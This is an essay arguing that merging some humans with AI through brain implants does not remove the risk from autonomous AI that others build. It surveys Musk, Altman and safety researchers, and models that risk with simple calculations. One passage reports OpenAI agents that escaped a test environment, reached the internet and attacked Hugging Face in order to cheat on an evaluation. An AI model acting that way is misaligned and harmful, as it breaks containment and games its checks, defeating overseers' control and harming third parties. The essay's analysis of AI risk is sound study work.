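# Why merging some humans with AI leaves open the risk from autonomous AI

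## Merging with AI as an answer to AI risk

Some technologists propose that humans deal with the danger of very capable AI by merging with it, usually through a device in the brain. The best-known proponents are Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, and Sam Altman, its chief executive. Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. Axios reported in *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) that he saw medicine as a step toward getting ahead of superhuman intelligence.

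A simple objection is that merging changes only the people who merge. It does not by itself change the autonomous AI that other people build, so merged people would still have to make that AI safe and get its builders to cooperate.

### The risk that merging should answer

The alignment problem is the problem of building AI that reliably pursues what its builders, or humanity, intend. It is hard partly because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behavior line by line. They set tasks, score the results and adjust the system toward whatever scored well. This produces a system that is good at getting high scores, which usually, but not always, makes it good at what the developers intended.

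In July 2026 OpenAI models running as agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment and reached the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to try to cheat on an internal evaluation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the episode did not show an independent intelligence, because the models were still trying to finish a task that humans had set and OpenAI was able to shut them down. That seems fair, but his account also describes the alignment problem well, since the models carried out a break-in that nobody had asked for, without rebelling. The worry is that people may not be able to shut down later systems that are much more capable than they are.

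Solving alignment would not remove the separate danger of misuse, in which an AI does exactly what its user wants and the user wants something terrible. There is also the coordination problem of getting separate actors to hold back when each may gain by going ahead. Being careful slows an AI company down, and its rivals may not wait.

### What counts as merging

A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer by recording brain activity, stimulating the brain, or both. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for LIFE magazine, describes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's BCI. An accident in 2016 left Arbaugh paralyzed from the neck down. In January 2024, a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

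BCIs could bear on AI safety in three ways. They could enhance people by giving them new senses or improving how they think, they could make merging with AI possible, or they could aid alignment by providing better data for teaching AI what humans want. A person who types answers for half an hour gives an AI little to learn from, and a recording of their brain over the same half hour might add a lot. It could show how funny, disgusting or exciting the person found something, where a typed answer might give only a yes or no. Developers might even train a model to imitate the thinking behind a sentence as well as the sentence. These ideas are speculative. Someone would first have to work out which signals go with which feelings, and the result may be no better than asking people for a score from one to ten. But an alignment aid only needs to read the brain, whereas enhancement and merging also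 need to write to it. The objection to merging also doesn't apply to an alignment aid, because it would produce an ordinary AI that understands people better, not one merged with a human.

Strictly, merging means coupling a person's brain and an AI so closely that the two think and act as one agent. A person coupled in this way is a merged human. "Augmented human" is a wider term that covers merged humans and anyone else whose thinking has been improved by technology, such as an implant, a genetic change or whole-brain emulation (a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain, also called an upload).

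The line between merging with an AI and using one is harder to draw. The fullest attempt is in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 explainer that the blogger Tim Urban wrote after interviewing Musk. Urban observes that people who need food say "I'm hungry", not that their limbic system, the older part of the brain that handles drives and emotions, is hungry. Musk expects people to talk about a merged AI in the same way: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." When the AI solved a problem, the person would feel that they had solved it, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being undecided. Urban admits that he found the idea hard to keep clear, and that he understood it one night but lost it the next day when he tried to explain it to a friend.

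Musk thinks the difference between using an AI and being one depends on bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between brain and machine. In his view, someone typing on a phone with two thumbs conveys information so slowly that the AI would do about as well without them.

An implant also leaves open the risk from autonomous AI. In the autumn of 2026, Neuralink showed a participant in a trial for people who have lost their speech calling up Grok, an AI agent, by thought and giving it a task, as Gubailovsky reported in Russian in *Neuralink Showed Control of the AI Agent Grok by Thought*. The implant did the job of a keyboard, and Grok remained a separate system that took a request.

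### What Musk and Altman proposed

Musk laid out the idea in a September 2016 interview that Altman (2016) published as *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. He described the brain as having a limbic system, which supplies instincts, and a cortex, which does the thinking. The two sometimes disagree, but he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. He said people now also have a third layer, a "digital tertiary self" made up of their email, phones, computers and applications. In his view, this layer already makes them "effectively superhuman", but the narrow channel between it and the cortex limits them. With a wide enough channel, he argued, a person would become an "AI human symbiote".

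Musk argued that if the technology becomes available to anyone who wants it, "then we solve the control problem as well." Nobody would need to fear an evil dictator AI, he said, because "we are the AI, collectively". He said he was predicting this outcome, not advocating it, and that it was the best of the alternatives he could think of.

"Control problem" is ambiguous here. In AI safety the phrase normally refers to keeping control of a system that is more capable than its makers, which is close to the alignment problem. But a minute or two earlier in the interview with Altman, Musk had said he was mainly worried that somebody would use a powerful AI badly, or steal one and use it badly, rather than that an AI would develop a will of its own "right off the bat". His remedy was to spread the technology widely, which he gave as the reason for founding OpenAI, and to combine that with the brain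 interface. This makes sense as an answer to concentrated power, because it would give everyone a share of the AI. It is a much weaker answer to the alignment problem, since a separate AI does not start pursuing what people want merely because those people have AI of their own.

By 2017 Musk's worry had grown. He told Urban that a small group might monopolize AI or that the AI itself might go rogue. He thought AI was more likely to turn on people the more separate it was from them, and that a tightly coupled AI would not be separate. He also said that digital superintelligence should not get too far along before a merged interface exists. Urban asked whether even a superb interface would be enough, given how slowly brains work next to computers. This is the human bottleneck, the limit that the slower human part sets on the performance of a combined human-AI system. Musk answered that far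 more bandwidth would help and that the direction was right, but he conceded that it would not solve every problem. Urban added that millions of merged people could keep a bad actor or a rogue AI in check. That hope depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how much effort defenders need to stop each unit of effort by an attacker.

Altman reached a similar place by thinking about rivalry. Altman, in *The Merge*, an essay from 2017, argues that when two species both want to be the dominant one and only one can be, they will come into conflict. It would be better to have a single team whose members all care about one another's well-being, and so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative is that humanity serves as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fades out. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main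 system.)

Altman uses "merge" much more loosely than Musk does. He would count electrodes in the brain, but also everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He thought the process had begun some years earlier, with phones and social media feeds steering what people do and feel. None of that is merging on the strict definition. A person and a chatbot are still two agents, however fond the person is of the chatbot, and the chatbot's maker can change it overnight.

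The essay also contains a premise that is in tension with its conclusion. Altman holds that superhuman AI will happen unless humanity destroys itself first, and that genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will happen too. Merged humans would therefore exist alongside superhuman AI, and the two would be a single team only if the AI joined it. Hudson's *We're not in the Merge*, a reply from December 2017, points out that Altman's version assumes the machines will want to bring people along. Altman's closing lines do ask the whole world to take the matter more seriously and warn that worldwide coordination is necessary and slow, so he did not offer the merge as a way around politics.

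### Keeping up and staying safe

These texts contain two promises that are easy to confuse. The first is that merged people will keep up with AI. At a Neuralink event in July 2019, Verdict reported, Musk said that "even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind", whereas a high-bandwidth interface would let people "go along for the ride". The fear here is that people will become irrelevant, like house cats, a comparison Musk made to Urban while adding that this would be a good outcome. The second promise is that humanity will be safe. At the same 2019 event, according to Axios, Musk said that Neuralink's purpose was ultimately "to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI". A year earlier, in an interview covered in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he had said that humans must merge with machines to overcome an "existential threat".

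If the implant works, its owner thinks faster and stays employable, mostly regardless of what other people do. But safety depends on every powerful AI in the world, including those that no merged person has any part in. The objection therefore applies to the claim that merging makes people safe, and someone could accept it completely and still want an implant to keep up.

Some recent backers make only the more modest promise. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI invested in January 2026 in the seed round of Merge Labs, a BCI company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, and Bloomberg put the round at $252 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Merge Labs' mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and does not claim that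 this would reduce the risk from AI. Others still hope for more. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* presents an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" as one of the breakthroughs humans will need to keep their collective grasp on the world.

Musk's position has shifted. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he suggested in October 2026 that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still voiced concern about AI safety. In Altman's essay, serving as a bootloader was the fate that a successful merge would avoid.

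### AI with no human inside

The objection concerns AI outside the merge, so it applies even if merging works, merged people stay well-intentioned, and they remain in charge of their AI component. Each of these assumptions is open to doubt. Urban, who is an enthusiast, points out that a device able to put information into a brain would let a hacker change someone's vote or identity without their noticing, and he calls this the scariest paragraph in his post. An AI component that quietly steered its owner would be just as bad. These are faults in the merge itself, which better engineering might fix.

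Unmerged AI, or autonomous AI, is AI that plans and acts with no human taking part in its decisions. Suppose a person asks an agent to write a large piece of software and then leaves it alone for a week. The agent is unmerged even though the person chose the goal and will look at the result, because no human thought goes into the thousands of choices it makes along the way, such as which files to open, what to do when a step fails, and whether a shortcut is acceptable.

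Arbaugh's cursor is at the other extreme. He moves it by thinking, and it stays put when he stops directing it. Even if the software behind it became far more sophisticated, a human would still be part of the system as long as the software could do nothing without his continuing thought. Plenty of systems fall between the two extremes, such as an agent that asks permission before doing anything risky. The more routinely its user clicks "yes", the closer it comes to the agent that nobody watched all week.

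An unmerged AI isn't necessarily misaligned. The week-long agent, for example, may do exactly what its user hoped. An unmerged AI also doesn't need goals of its own. OpenAI's agents were working on a task that humans had given them when they attacked Hugging Face. How a person gives the order doesn't change whether the agent is unmerged. The trial participant who called up Grok by thought started an unmerged agent, and a fully merged human could start one too.

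An outside developer is a company, state or group that builds unmerged AI regardless of what merged humans do. Musk's condition in 2016 was that anyone who wants the interface can have it. An outside developer might not want it, or might take it and keep building unmerged AI.

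## The objection, premise by premise

The objection starts from that outside developer. In full, it runs:

1. One sufficiently capable misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe for everyone.
2. Merging changes only the people who merge and their own AI.
3. Some outside developers will be able and willing to build unmerged AI.
4. Being merged does not by itself enable people to prevent such a system or to withstand it.

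So merging some humans leaves the risk from autonomous AI open.

The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, which is that there is a real chance at least one unmerged AI is misaligned. That chance exists as long as nobody has solved the alignment problem. A real chance is enough, because the argument concludes only that a risk remains.

According to The Nation (2026), Altman sees two possible futures, one in which superintelligence gets rid of humanity and one in which humanity survives by merging with it. If the four premises are right, a third is possible, in which people merge with AI but a superintelligence built by someone else still gets rid of them.

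### One dangerous AI among many

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains, including new ones. It describes two routes to disaster. On the gradual route, people hand more and more decisions to AGIs until they are very hard to take back. On the sudden route, AGIs quickly become far more numerous or intelligent, perhaps because a breakthrough lets them run on much less hardware, or because they get good at improving their own software.

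An AGI could be dangerous without hating anyone. Extra resources and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so an AGI indifferent to people could do them terrible harm while pursuing something else. It could also be dangerous without being a genius. All else equal, an AGI that thought only twice as fast as a person would beat that person at any intellectual task with a time limit.

Premise 1, that a single AI could be enough, really fits only a sudden loss of control. If people lose control gradually, they lose it to many AIs, and no single system is responsible. Merging would still leave that risk open, because outside developers would supply many of those AIs.

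The best reason to doubt premise 1 is that other AIs could stop a dangerous one. Goertzel and Pitt, whose proposal Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss, want a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that police one another, so that if one goes wrong the others can stop it. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that this guards against one bad system but not against a flaw that most of the systems share. They add that even a network a hundred times more intelligent than a purely human one could encounter something more sophisticated than itself.

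I think the exchange mostly shows how much depends on the word "sufficiently".

How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on the defenses it faces, and merged humans with good AI of their own might raise that threshold considerably. The reply that many merged humans could hold a dangerous AI in check builds on this idea.

### Side effects of merging

Premise 2, that merging changes only the merged people and their own AI, is close to true by definition if it concerns direct effects. But merging could also affect other AI indirectly, through discoveries that merged people make. If merged researchers worked out how to build AI that reliably does what people intend, a company with no merged staff could use the method.

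Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to the development of superintelligence, take this possibility seriously. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell whether they knew how to make gold or only felt that they did. It suggests that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking more of biotechnology than implants, and more of modestly smarter humans than human-AI hybrids, but a merged researcher who gained the same self-awareness would be just as useful.

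Other side effects could make things worse. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a 2021 forum post, niplav points out that the people making AI more capable would probably get the implants too. If the devices made everyone cleverer without making them wiser, alignment research would not catch up with their work. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* raises a related worry that scientists who had partly decoded how the brain stores thoughts might give AI researchers ideas before anyone had finished the implant.

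So premise 2 is defensible only if it includes the word "directly". The reply that augmented humans could stay ahead of autonomous AI partly assumes that the helpful side effects will come first.

### Who would still build unmerged AI

Premise 3 needs only one developer who is both able and willing. Some developer seems likely to be willing, since the human part of a merged system would slow it down and a competitor could gain by leaving it out. niplav raises the opposite possibility, that biological humans with vastly greater intelligence might make superintelligent AI unnecessary. This would stop every developer only if merged humans did all the work that people want from AI, at a price nobody could undercut. Merging also requires somebody to make the AI half. Its makers would probably run and test it before coupling it to anyone, and a system that can plan and act during those tests is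 an unmerged AI.

A more promising way to challenge premise 3 is to make developers unable to build such systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that governments have brought many technologies under international regulation, and that cutting-edge research tends to need investments large enough for others to detect. But they warn that a single nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe. Enforcement also gets harder as more developers become able to build capable AI. Still, premise 3 is a prediction about what people will do, and people can act to make it false. Those who reply that augmented humans could govern AI development are proposing a way to do this.

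### What merged people could do about it

The most interesting challenge to premise 4, that merging doesn't by itself let people prevent or withstand a dangerous AI, comes from work on whole-brain emulation. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if emulations arrived before advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book from 2015, he thought a "second transition" to AI might follow. As in the objection, the first technology doesn't stop people from building the second.

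But Bostrom also saw reasons why the second transition might go better than a direct jump to AI. The emulations would already be numerous and fast, so the arrival of AI would be less explosive by comparison. An AI is probably easier to control when the gap between it and its controllers is smaller. And whoever led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without close rivals. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear once the second is included.

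Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly think that AGIs that came after uploads could still grow more powerful than the uploads. But they think uploads who already had some of the advantages of being digital would find the AGIs easier to control, "at least for a while".

These arguments apply only in part to merging. Someone with enough hardware could copy an upload a thousand times and run every copy faster, but a merged human still has one biological brain working at the usual speed. If the case that uploads could hold off later AI rests on their numbers and speed, it is weaker for merged humans.

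niplav mentions one more possibility, a "pivotal act", which is a single action that averts the looming catastrophe. Greatly enhanced people might be able to find one and carry it out. An example would be disabling every project that was about to build a dangerous AI. This would defeat the objection if it worked, but the merged group would need a large lead and a willingness to impose its decision on everyone else. Even then the act would be doing the protecting, and merging would only have made the act possible. The replies about staying ahead and about holding a dangerous AI in check both attack premise 4, and they have to explain what merged people would actually do with their advantage.

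### Not enough, or no help at all?

The objection has a weak version, that merging is not enough to remove the risk from outside developers, and a strong version, that merging does nothing to reduce that risk.

Only the weak version follows from the premises. Premise 4 is that merging does not *by itself* let people prevent or withstand a dangerous AI, but merging could still help. The strong version requires a further premise, that merging does not indirectly improve what outside developers build, how safely they build it, or how well everyone else copes when something goes wrong. Nobody has shown that, and the prospect of better alignment research is a good reason to doubt it.

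Several people who supply the objection's premises accept the weak version and reject the strong one. Sotala and Yampolskiy think some AGIs will probably outperform uploads in every field eventually. But they list merging with machines, along with regulation and confining AGIs, among the most promising medium-term proposals, and suggest that uploads might help control unsafe AGIs until someone develops safe ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also favor augmenting humans, but insist in If Anyone Builds It that augmentation is "no substitute for putting a halt to AI R&D".

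The weak version is sufficient to rebut Musk's 2016 claim that widespread merging would solve the control problem "as well". If merging isn't enough, people who are counting on it need a second plan. The weak version doesn't establish how much of the risk that plan has to deal with, since merging might remove nearly all of it or hardly any.

### How the risk adds up across developers

A simple calculation shows why a partial solution can leave so much risk behind. Suppose there are *m* outside developers, and that in any year each has a chance *p* of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that one developer gets through the year safely is 1 − *p*. The chance that they all do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *m* times, so the chance that at least one of them fails is

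1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

Take *p* to be 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Outside developers | Years | Chance of at least one loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 10 | 33% |
| 20 | 10 | 98% |

Merging affects the yearly risk only if it changes *m* or *p*, so who merges and what they do afterwards matter much more than how many people merge. If ten of the twenty developers merged and gave up building unmerged AI, the risk would fall from 33% to 18%. It would stay at 33% if a billion of their customers got implants and the developers carried on as before.

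Suppose merged humans persuade eighteen of the twenty developers to stop. The yearly risk drops to 4%, a large enough improvement to refute the strong version of the objection. But two developers over ten years pose the same 33% risk as twenty do in one year. To keep the ten-year risk from those two below 1%, each would need a yearly chance of failure of about one in 2,000, a fortieth of what the example assumes, and reducing it that far is mostly alignment work.

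The formula assumes that the developers' failures are independent. But many developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's AI may well be present in another's. In the extreme case, they all fail together or not at all. The yearly risk is then 2% whether there are two developers or twenty, so persuading eighteen of the twenty to stop would not reduce it.

It also assumes that *p* stays the same. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by the economist James Miller that each developer takes more risks when there are more of them, because each reasons that if it doesn't take a gamble, somebody else might take it first. If competition among twenty developers pushed *p* from 2% to 3%, the yearly risk would be 46% instead of 33%. Removing competitors would then reduce both the number of developers and the risk from each. Over time, *p* could also rise as systems become more capable,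 or fall as safety methods improve or a near miss makes everyone more careful.

Finally, treating every loss of control as a catastrophe builds premise 1 into the numbers. If defenders could contain nine failures out of ten, twenty developers would produce a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 4%, the same as two developers without containment. The prospect of such a reduction is a large part of why the idea that merged humans could hold a dangerous AI in check is appealing.

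Setting *p* to zero would not make everyone safe either. Seth Herd's 2024 forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* supposes that developers solve alignment and use the solution to build AGI that follows orders. Unless someone prevents it, more and more people get such systems. Their owners then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking even though all would be better off if nobody did. They play it only once, and whoever attacks first probably wins. Herd isn't writing about merging, but the danger he describes comes from the number of people who control an AGI, and giving some of them implants wouldn't reduce that number.

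### If everyone merged

The objection applies even if every adult on Earth is merged. Suppose one of them, an engineer, has a large piece of software to finish by morning, but her brain has to sleep. Before going to bed, she starts an AI agent, gives it the job and disconnects. Until she wakes, the agent works without being merged with anyone.

The claim that everyone is merged is about people, and the claim that no unmerged AI exists is about software, so either can be true without the other. In the engineer's world, everyone is merged but unmerged AI exists. In 1950, only the second claim was true, because nobody had merged with AI and there was no AI that could plan and act for itself.

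Universal merging could even increase the number of potential developers. If there were five billion merged adults and one in a million started an agent like the engineer's on a given night, there would be five thousand agents. Most would be harmless, and if a dangerous system needs a giant data center, few people could run one at home. But if merging makes everyone a brilliant AI engineer, *m* would have to include individuals as well as AI companies.

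Most of these people would only want some sleep, but others might have stronger reasons to let an AI act freely. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss why the owner of an AI that only answers questions might do this, and they cite Miller's example of a person close to death. To someone who cares mainly about surviving, even a small chance that a dangerous AI will save them is better than near-certain death. Some designers might also free an AI on principle, because they think advanced minds deserve more freedom. A well-intentioned merged human could easily hold that view.

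Merged people could agree never to leave an agent running unattended, or manufacturers could make every AI component stop when its owner falls asleep. Either measure might work if it also covered AI that had never been part of a merge. But somebody would have to write and enforce these rules about AI, and unmerged people could adopt them now.

Some people will refuse to merge with AI. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist writing about Musk's plan to increase production of Neuralink's chips, asks readers whether they would accept an implant that safely made them more intelligent. Plenty would presumably say no, for religious reasons, because they distrust the manufacturer, or because they like their brains as they are. Refusing wouldn't make them AI developers, but it would give them a reason to want powerful AI outside their heads, since they would be competing with people who have it inside.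 A company serving those customers would be an outside developer with a large market.

Making everyone merge would create its own dangers. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a prediction by the legal scholar George Annas and colleagues that genetic engineering of humans would eventually lead to war between modified and unmodified people. Annas and colleagues were not writing about brain implants, and war is a strong prediction, but forced surgery could plausibly start one. Compulsion would also depart from Musk's proposal, which was to offer the interface to anyone who wanted it.

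### Where people have made the objection

Nobody seems to have written about this objection at length. It appears in surveys, forum posts and essays, usually in a paragraph or two of a piece about something else, and often with a premise missing.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey contains most of the objection's premises, though they don't combine them into an argument about what merging leaves undone. They cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that uploads would be less competitive than AGIs native to a digital environment unless the uploads became radically non-human. They also cite the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers but thought this would keep people level with AGIs for only a couple of extra decades. They make the point about a single uncooperative nation in a separate discussion of regulation.

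An early version appeared in the press in 2017, when Musk said that people might avoid irrelevance by becoming cyborgs. Replying in The Conversation, Milford accepted that humans might be useful in a combined system at first, but thought there might be less reason to include them at all as the technology improved. That supports premise 3 by giving developers a motive to leave humans out, although Milford was writing about whether people would stay relevant rather than whether they would be safe.

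In 2021, niplav set out to collect arguments against using brain-computer interfaces for alignment, having found them mostly in short form on Twitter. One is that a human-AI pair might lose out to systems with no human part. niplav writes more about problems inside the merge, such as an AI with write access to a person's brain taking control of that person. The wider debate typically has the same emphasis, which may be why the objection about other people's AI has had less attention.

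Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, came closer to the present argument in a reply to *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 forum post that called for humans to enhance themselves before they lose control of AI. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Shulman (2023) predicted that the available enhancements would not let people keep up with AGI for more than a few weeks or months, so any benefit would have to come from better early decisions, such as getting the first AGIs aligned. He makes the weak version of the objection and explains how merging might still help.

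*Four visions of transformative AI success* (2024), by Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, describes four futures that people in AI safety are working toward: helpful AI assistants, autonomous AIs with good values, supercharged human brains (which includes merging), and not building such AI at all. A commenter replied that different people would pursue several of these at the same time, so any plan for just one must include very strict worldwide enforcement. This is the most general form of the objection, and it applies to the other futures as much as to merging.

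The most explicit statement comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who write in *If Anyone Builds It* that making humans smarter than Einstein is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They think augmented researchers might solve alignment given years or decades, but not in an arms race against companies that aren't waiting for the answer, so the race has to stop first.

Enthusiasts for merging often ignore the problem. Strad, a recent graduate who was worried about AI and took comfort in the idea, suggests in a forum essay that making AI part of people might tie its motives to theirs. The essay raises sensible doubts about whether merged people would still feel human or be in full control, but doesn't consider AI that somebody else builds. niplav could find no public explanation, even from professionals, of what merging with an AI would involve or how it would make AI go well, and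 was worried that a company had been founded on the idea. Many of the critics' answers are short, probably because without a detailed plan they have had little to answer except a slogan.

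## Why developers would still build AI without a human inside

If merging worked, developers could build AI with or without a person inside it. The main reason to leave the person out is that a human brain would slow the AI down, and the gap would widen as computers got faster.

Several writers have made this argument about merging, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss, argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a hybrid would hardly matter. The hybrid would be almost identical to an AI with no human in it, so he concluded that merging would be pointless. Kurzweil's forecast that merging would give people only a couple of decades is based on the same argument.

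Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that whether the person would vanish into the machine depends on how engineers augment the brain. An add-on that worked like extra cortex and gradually grew together with the original might leave someone roughly human, with the same values, but one that worked nothing like a brain might not. This answers that worry fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about speed. Sotala and Yampolskiy prefer uploading partly because any remaining biological component would slow a person down.

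Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considers whether humans could keep control of AI by combining with it into a cyborg. He argues that the person gains at first by adding narrow AI skills. But the AI keeps improving while the brain stays the same, so the human becomes "nothing but a bottleneck" and eventually has no role. Somebody might remove the human deliberately, or the human might stay attached without affecting anything. He concedes in a footnote that genetic enhancement or uploading could address this, but in his view only by replacing humanity with essentially another species.

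niplav describes when the bottleneck moves. As long as the AI is worse than the person at most of a job, the AI limits the pair. Once it passes human level at most of the skills involved, the person does. Slow thinking is one cause, and another is translation, because the AI may come to use concepts so alien that turning them into ideas a person can follow takes real work. Milford's piece in The Conversation has an example of this second problem. In a military setting, the obvious job for the human brain is to check that decisions are ethical, but it's unclear how anyone could check a conclusion that rests on more data than a brain can take in.

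### What the human part costs

None of these writers puts a number on the cost of keeping the person. A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law makes it easy to do so. Let *h* be the share of a job that needs a human, and suppose machines do the rest *s* times faster than a person would. The human share takes as long as it ever did, and the rest takes (1 − *h*)/*s* of the original time. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

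1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a job would take an unaided person 100 hours, that a human still does 10% of it (*h*), and that the machine does the rest 100 times as fast as a person would (*s*). The human part takes 10 hours and the machine part takes 0.9, so the job is done only about nine times as fast as before. The machine is idle for more than nine-tenths of the 10.9 hours.

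Musk's bandwidth argument amounts to a claim that communication takes up most of those 10 hours. Suppose it takes up 8 of them, and a perfect interface removes all 8. The job then takes 2.9 hours, and the speed-up is about 34, nearly four times what the same person achieved with a keyboard. Bandwidth could therefore matter a great deal.

But the person spends the other 2 hours thinking, and a better connection doesn't speed that up. A system with no human in it also saves the 8 hours of communication, and it does the thinking at machine speed. It finishes in 0.92 hours, a speed-up of about 109 times.

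The gap between the merged human and the unmerged AI depends heavily on how fast the machines are:

| Speed of the machine part | Human with an ordinary interface | Human with a perfect interface | No human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a person | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| 100 times a person | 9 | 34 | 109 |
| 1,000 times a person | 10 | 48 | 1,087 |

When the machines are only ten times faster than a person, the merged human is slightly behind, and a developer might accept that in return for some human judgment. When they are a thousand times faster, the merged human is more than twenty times slower than the machines alone. However fast the machines get, the merged human can't exceed 50 times a person's speed, because the 2 hours of human thinking remain. So merging would look best when it was new, and early successes would be a poor guide to later performance. niplav similarly argues that if an implant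 made people twice as good at overseeing AI, the benefit would be gone as soon as the AI became twice as capable.

The formula leaves out, for example, that the machine could work on another project while the person thinks. That would raise the company's total output, but each project would still wait for its human, and humans have limited hours. At 2 hours per project, someone who works 2,000 hours a year can serve a thousand projects. After that, the company needs another merged employee, with another salary and another operation, whereas it only needs more hardware to run another copy of an unmerged AI.

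A merged human could also delegate more, and the speed penalty would almost disappear if *h* were small enough. With machines a hundred times faster than people, a merged system comes within about 10% of an unmerged one's speed only if the human does no more than a thousandth of the work, or one hour of a job that would take a person a thousand hours. In that hour the person might approve a few major decisions while the AI made many thousands of others alone. This is close to the case of the software agent that works for a week before its user looks at the result, and that case counts as unmerged.

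I think the main difficulty with merging as a way to stay competitive is that people who remain in charge of what their AI does slow it down. They can regain the speed by deciding less, but then they have mostly built the kind of autonomous system that merging was supposed to make unnecessary. In the extreme case, which Yampolskiy describes, the human is still attached but no longer affects anything.

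### Ten bits per second

The example assumed that communication takes up most of the human's time. There is some evidence that it doesn't.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They base the estimate on how many different outcomes a person can choose among in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

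Musk would presumably attribute the low rate to slow fingers. Zheng and Meister test this explanation with blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so memorizing one means absorbing 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of just under 12 bits per second. Finger speed matters little during this stage, yet the rate is about the same as for typing.

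The estimate is rough, since the measurements that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to 39 for speech and as much as 50 for recognizing objects. But a factor of five either way changes little in a comparison between people and machines. When AI systems play the video game StarCraft against humans in tournaments, they must slow their actions to a rate that humans can sustain.

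Zheng and Meister apply all this to Neuralink in a passage headed "The Musk illusion". People have one thought at a time, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. But people feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express, because they could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he had. Meister told Scientific American that Musk could do as well with a telephone.

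Most people type more slowly than experts, so they have some room for improvement. In a Finnish study, 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words a minute on average (The New York Times, 2024), which by the same method is about 4 bits per second. An implant might double or triple that rate, but so might dictation, since speech at the pace of a lecture comes to about 13 bits per second on Zheng and Meister's figures.

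If they are right, the earlier example overstated the benefit of merging. Suppose the human spends only 2 of the 10 hours communicating and the other 8 thinking. With machines a hundred times faster than a person, a perfect interface raises the speed-up from 9 to only 11, instead of 34. The system with no human still reaches 102.

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the figure of 10 bits per second. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* estimates that the body needs about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 major groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, sampled 10 times a second. Paradromics makes implants,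 so it has a commercial reason to want the higher figure. It also argues that completing a task is not the same as experiencing it, and that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is no substitute for seeing it.

These are good reasons to want a fast implant if you are paralyzed or blind, but they give little support to merging as a way to keep up with AI. A person helps run an AI by making decisions, not by supplying data about the position of their body. The critics and Zheng and Meister agree about decisions more than they seem to. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister's case was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

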